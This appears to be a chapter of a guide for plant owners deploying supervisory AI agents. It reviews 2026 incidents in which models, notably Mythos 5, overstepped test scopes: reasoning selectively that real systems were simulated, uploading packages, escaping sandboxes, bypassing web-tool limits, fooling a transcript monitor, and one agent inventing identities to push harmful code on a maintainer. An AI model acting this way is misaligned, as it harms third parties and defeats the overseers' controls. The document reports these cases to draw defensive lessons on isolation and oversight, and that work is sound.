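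In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements. It now also blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which is a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

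The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from that run on its own, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of these responses to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, or in about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but was about as likely to go ahead as before. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it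 in 22 per cent of replays.

A reminder to stay within the permitted scope worked well at first, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 55 per cent one turn later and 40 per cent three turns later. A supervisory agent may run for weeks on instructions it read at the start, so a limit stated only in those instructions may lose its effect.

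These percentages are approximate because the replays could not fully reproduce the original environments and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single figure.

Anthropic compared several models in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, but their statement alone offers little reassurance of this, because Mythos 5 had given the same reason when it was wrong.

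The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and raised no alarm, though it caught the other incidents. ADMIT avoids this problem by not counting an LLM's diagnosis as evidence.

### Rehearsals that rely on telling the agent nothing is real

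In most of the dry runs in simulated plants, the agent only proposes an action and separate software simulates it, so it matters little whether the agent thinks the plant is real. But during a rehearsal before deployment, the agent may itself operate a copy of the plant or computer system, and its operators may tell it that nothing it does has real effects.

Suppose an operator tells an agent that a cooling plant is simulated, but someone has entered the real plant's network address. Believing the plant is simulated, the agent no longer has its main reason for caution, so it tries an extreme setpoint to see what will happen, which is a reasonable thing to do in a simulation. Temperatures in the real plant start to change, and the agent takes this as a sign that the simulator is good.

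A rehearsal should therefore be safe even when the label is false. The agent's sandbox should have no route to the live equipment and no credentials that the equipment would accept. Someone should check for both before each rehearsal, since Anthropic and its partner had each believed the connection was closed. The limits on the live plant should also stay in force throughout, so that in the example the safety layer would refuse the extreme setpoint whatever the operator had told the agent.

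Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now asks testers to phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the agent has no internet access. The instruction still applies if someone connects the wrong cable and gives the agent access. The claim would then mislead the agent, and later evidence that it is online may not correct its mistake.

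The software that delivers commands could also state in every reply to the agent whether the command went to the live plant or the copy. It would have to check the actual connection, because a setting could be wrong in the same way as the prompt. The replays suggest that a plain statement works better than indirect signs, and repeating it would keep its effect from fading.

An agent's behaviour in a rehearsal may not predict its behaviour in live operation, even when the rehearsal is well isolated. The agent may take risks because it has correctly recognised a simulation, which does not prove that it would endanger a real plant. Even if it behaves safely in rehearsal, it may still mistake a real plant for a simulated one when its instructions describe the plant that way.

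### Open internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools for a security exercise, and the case did not involve an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and counts an action as unsanctioned if it went beyond the scope of the test. The report gives the totals, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the number of Mythos 5 runs affected.

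| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These rates are unreliable for both models because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

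In the most serious case, that agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It judged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that people's vigilance had prevented the worst outcomes where no technical barrier would have reliably done so.

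Errors in the set-up contributed to the failures. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had given them no instructions to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because it had not thought them necessary.

The agents needed only a few download sites but had access to the whole internet. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The same thing could happen in a plant. An owner who replaces the model behind a supervisory agent should review its allowlist, even if the agent's job stays the same, because the new model may use a permission in ways the old one never did.

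AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, about three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. Detection took much longer at OpenAI, where 11 days passed between the renewed internet access and the alert that led staff to stop the test. Even three days would be far too slow for a process like OperAItor's, where one failed pump can stop the plant within minutes. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

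### Workarounds on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported cases outside the security tests in which Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that a site had restricted, or got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. The company judges that the cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

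In one form, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site accepted such tips from anyone, so an allowlist that included it would not have prevented the submission, but read-only access would have.

The workarounds in Claude's own tool are another failure of complete mediation. They also show that an agent may respond to a limit by looking for another way to get the same effect. Engineers reviewing a safety layer's log should therefore check both each refusal and what the agent did next.

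Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A software company can do this for its tests, but a supervisory agent has to stay connected to its equipment.

### Better isolation or better-behaved models

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because the models used a connection that should not have existed. Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added software that blocks attempts to leave a sandbox, and asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test.

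This explanation only partly covers the OpenAI case, in which the sandboxes had no direct internet connection and agents got out through previously unknown flaws. More isolation would have helped there too, particularly around the shared service, but an owner cannot be certain of having found every flaw. Anthropic therefore holds that Claude should behave well even when the other layers fail. This matters even more for a supervisory agent because of that permanent connection.

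Better training can probably improve that behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulated tests, it was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. But nobody can yet reliably measure how a model will behave when its operators are wrong about its surroundings. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problems with Mythos 5. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

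For a plant owner, isolation comes first because an engineer can test whether a sandbox can reach a live chiller, and repeat the test after every network change. The owner has no comparable test of a model's conduct and mostly has to rely on what its developer reports.

Developers' first reports can be wrong. Within six weeks of publishing its first account, Anthropic found a fourth incident and changed its explanation of the others. METR and Redwood have independently examined part of the OpenAI incident. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, but Anthropic itself has written most of the detailed analysis published on them.
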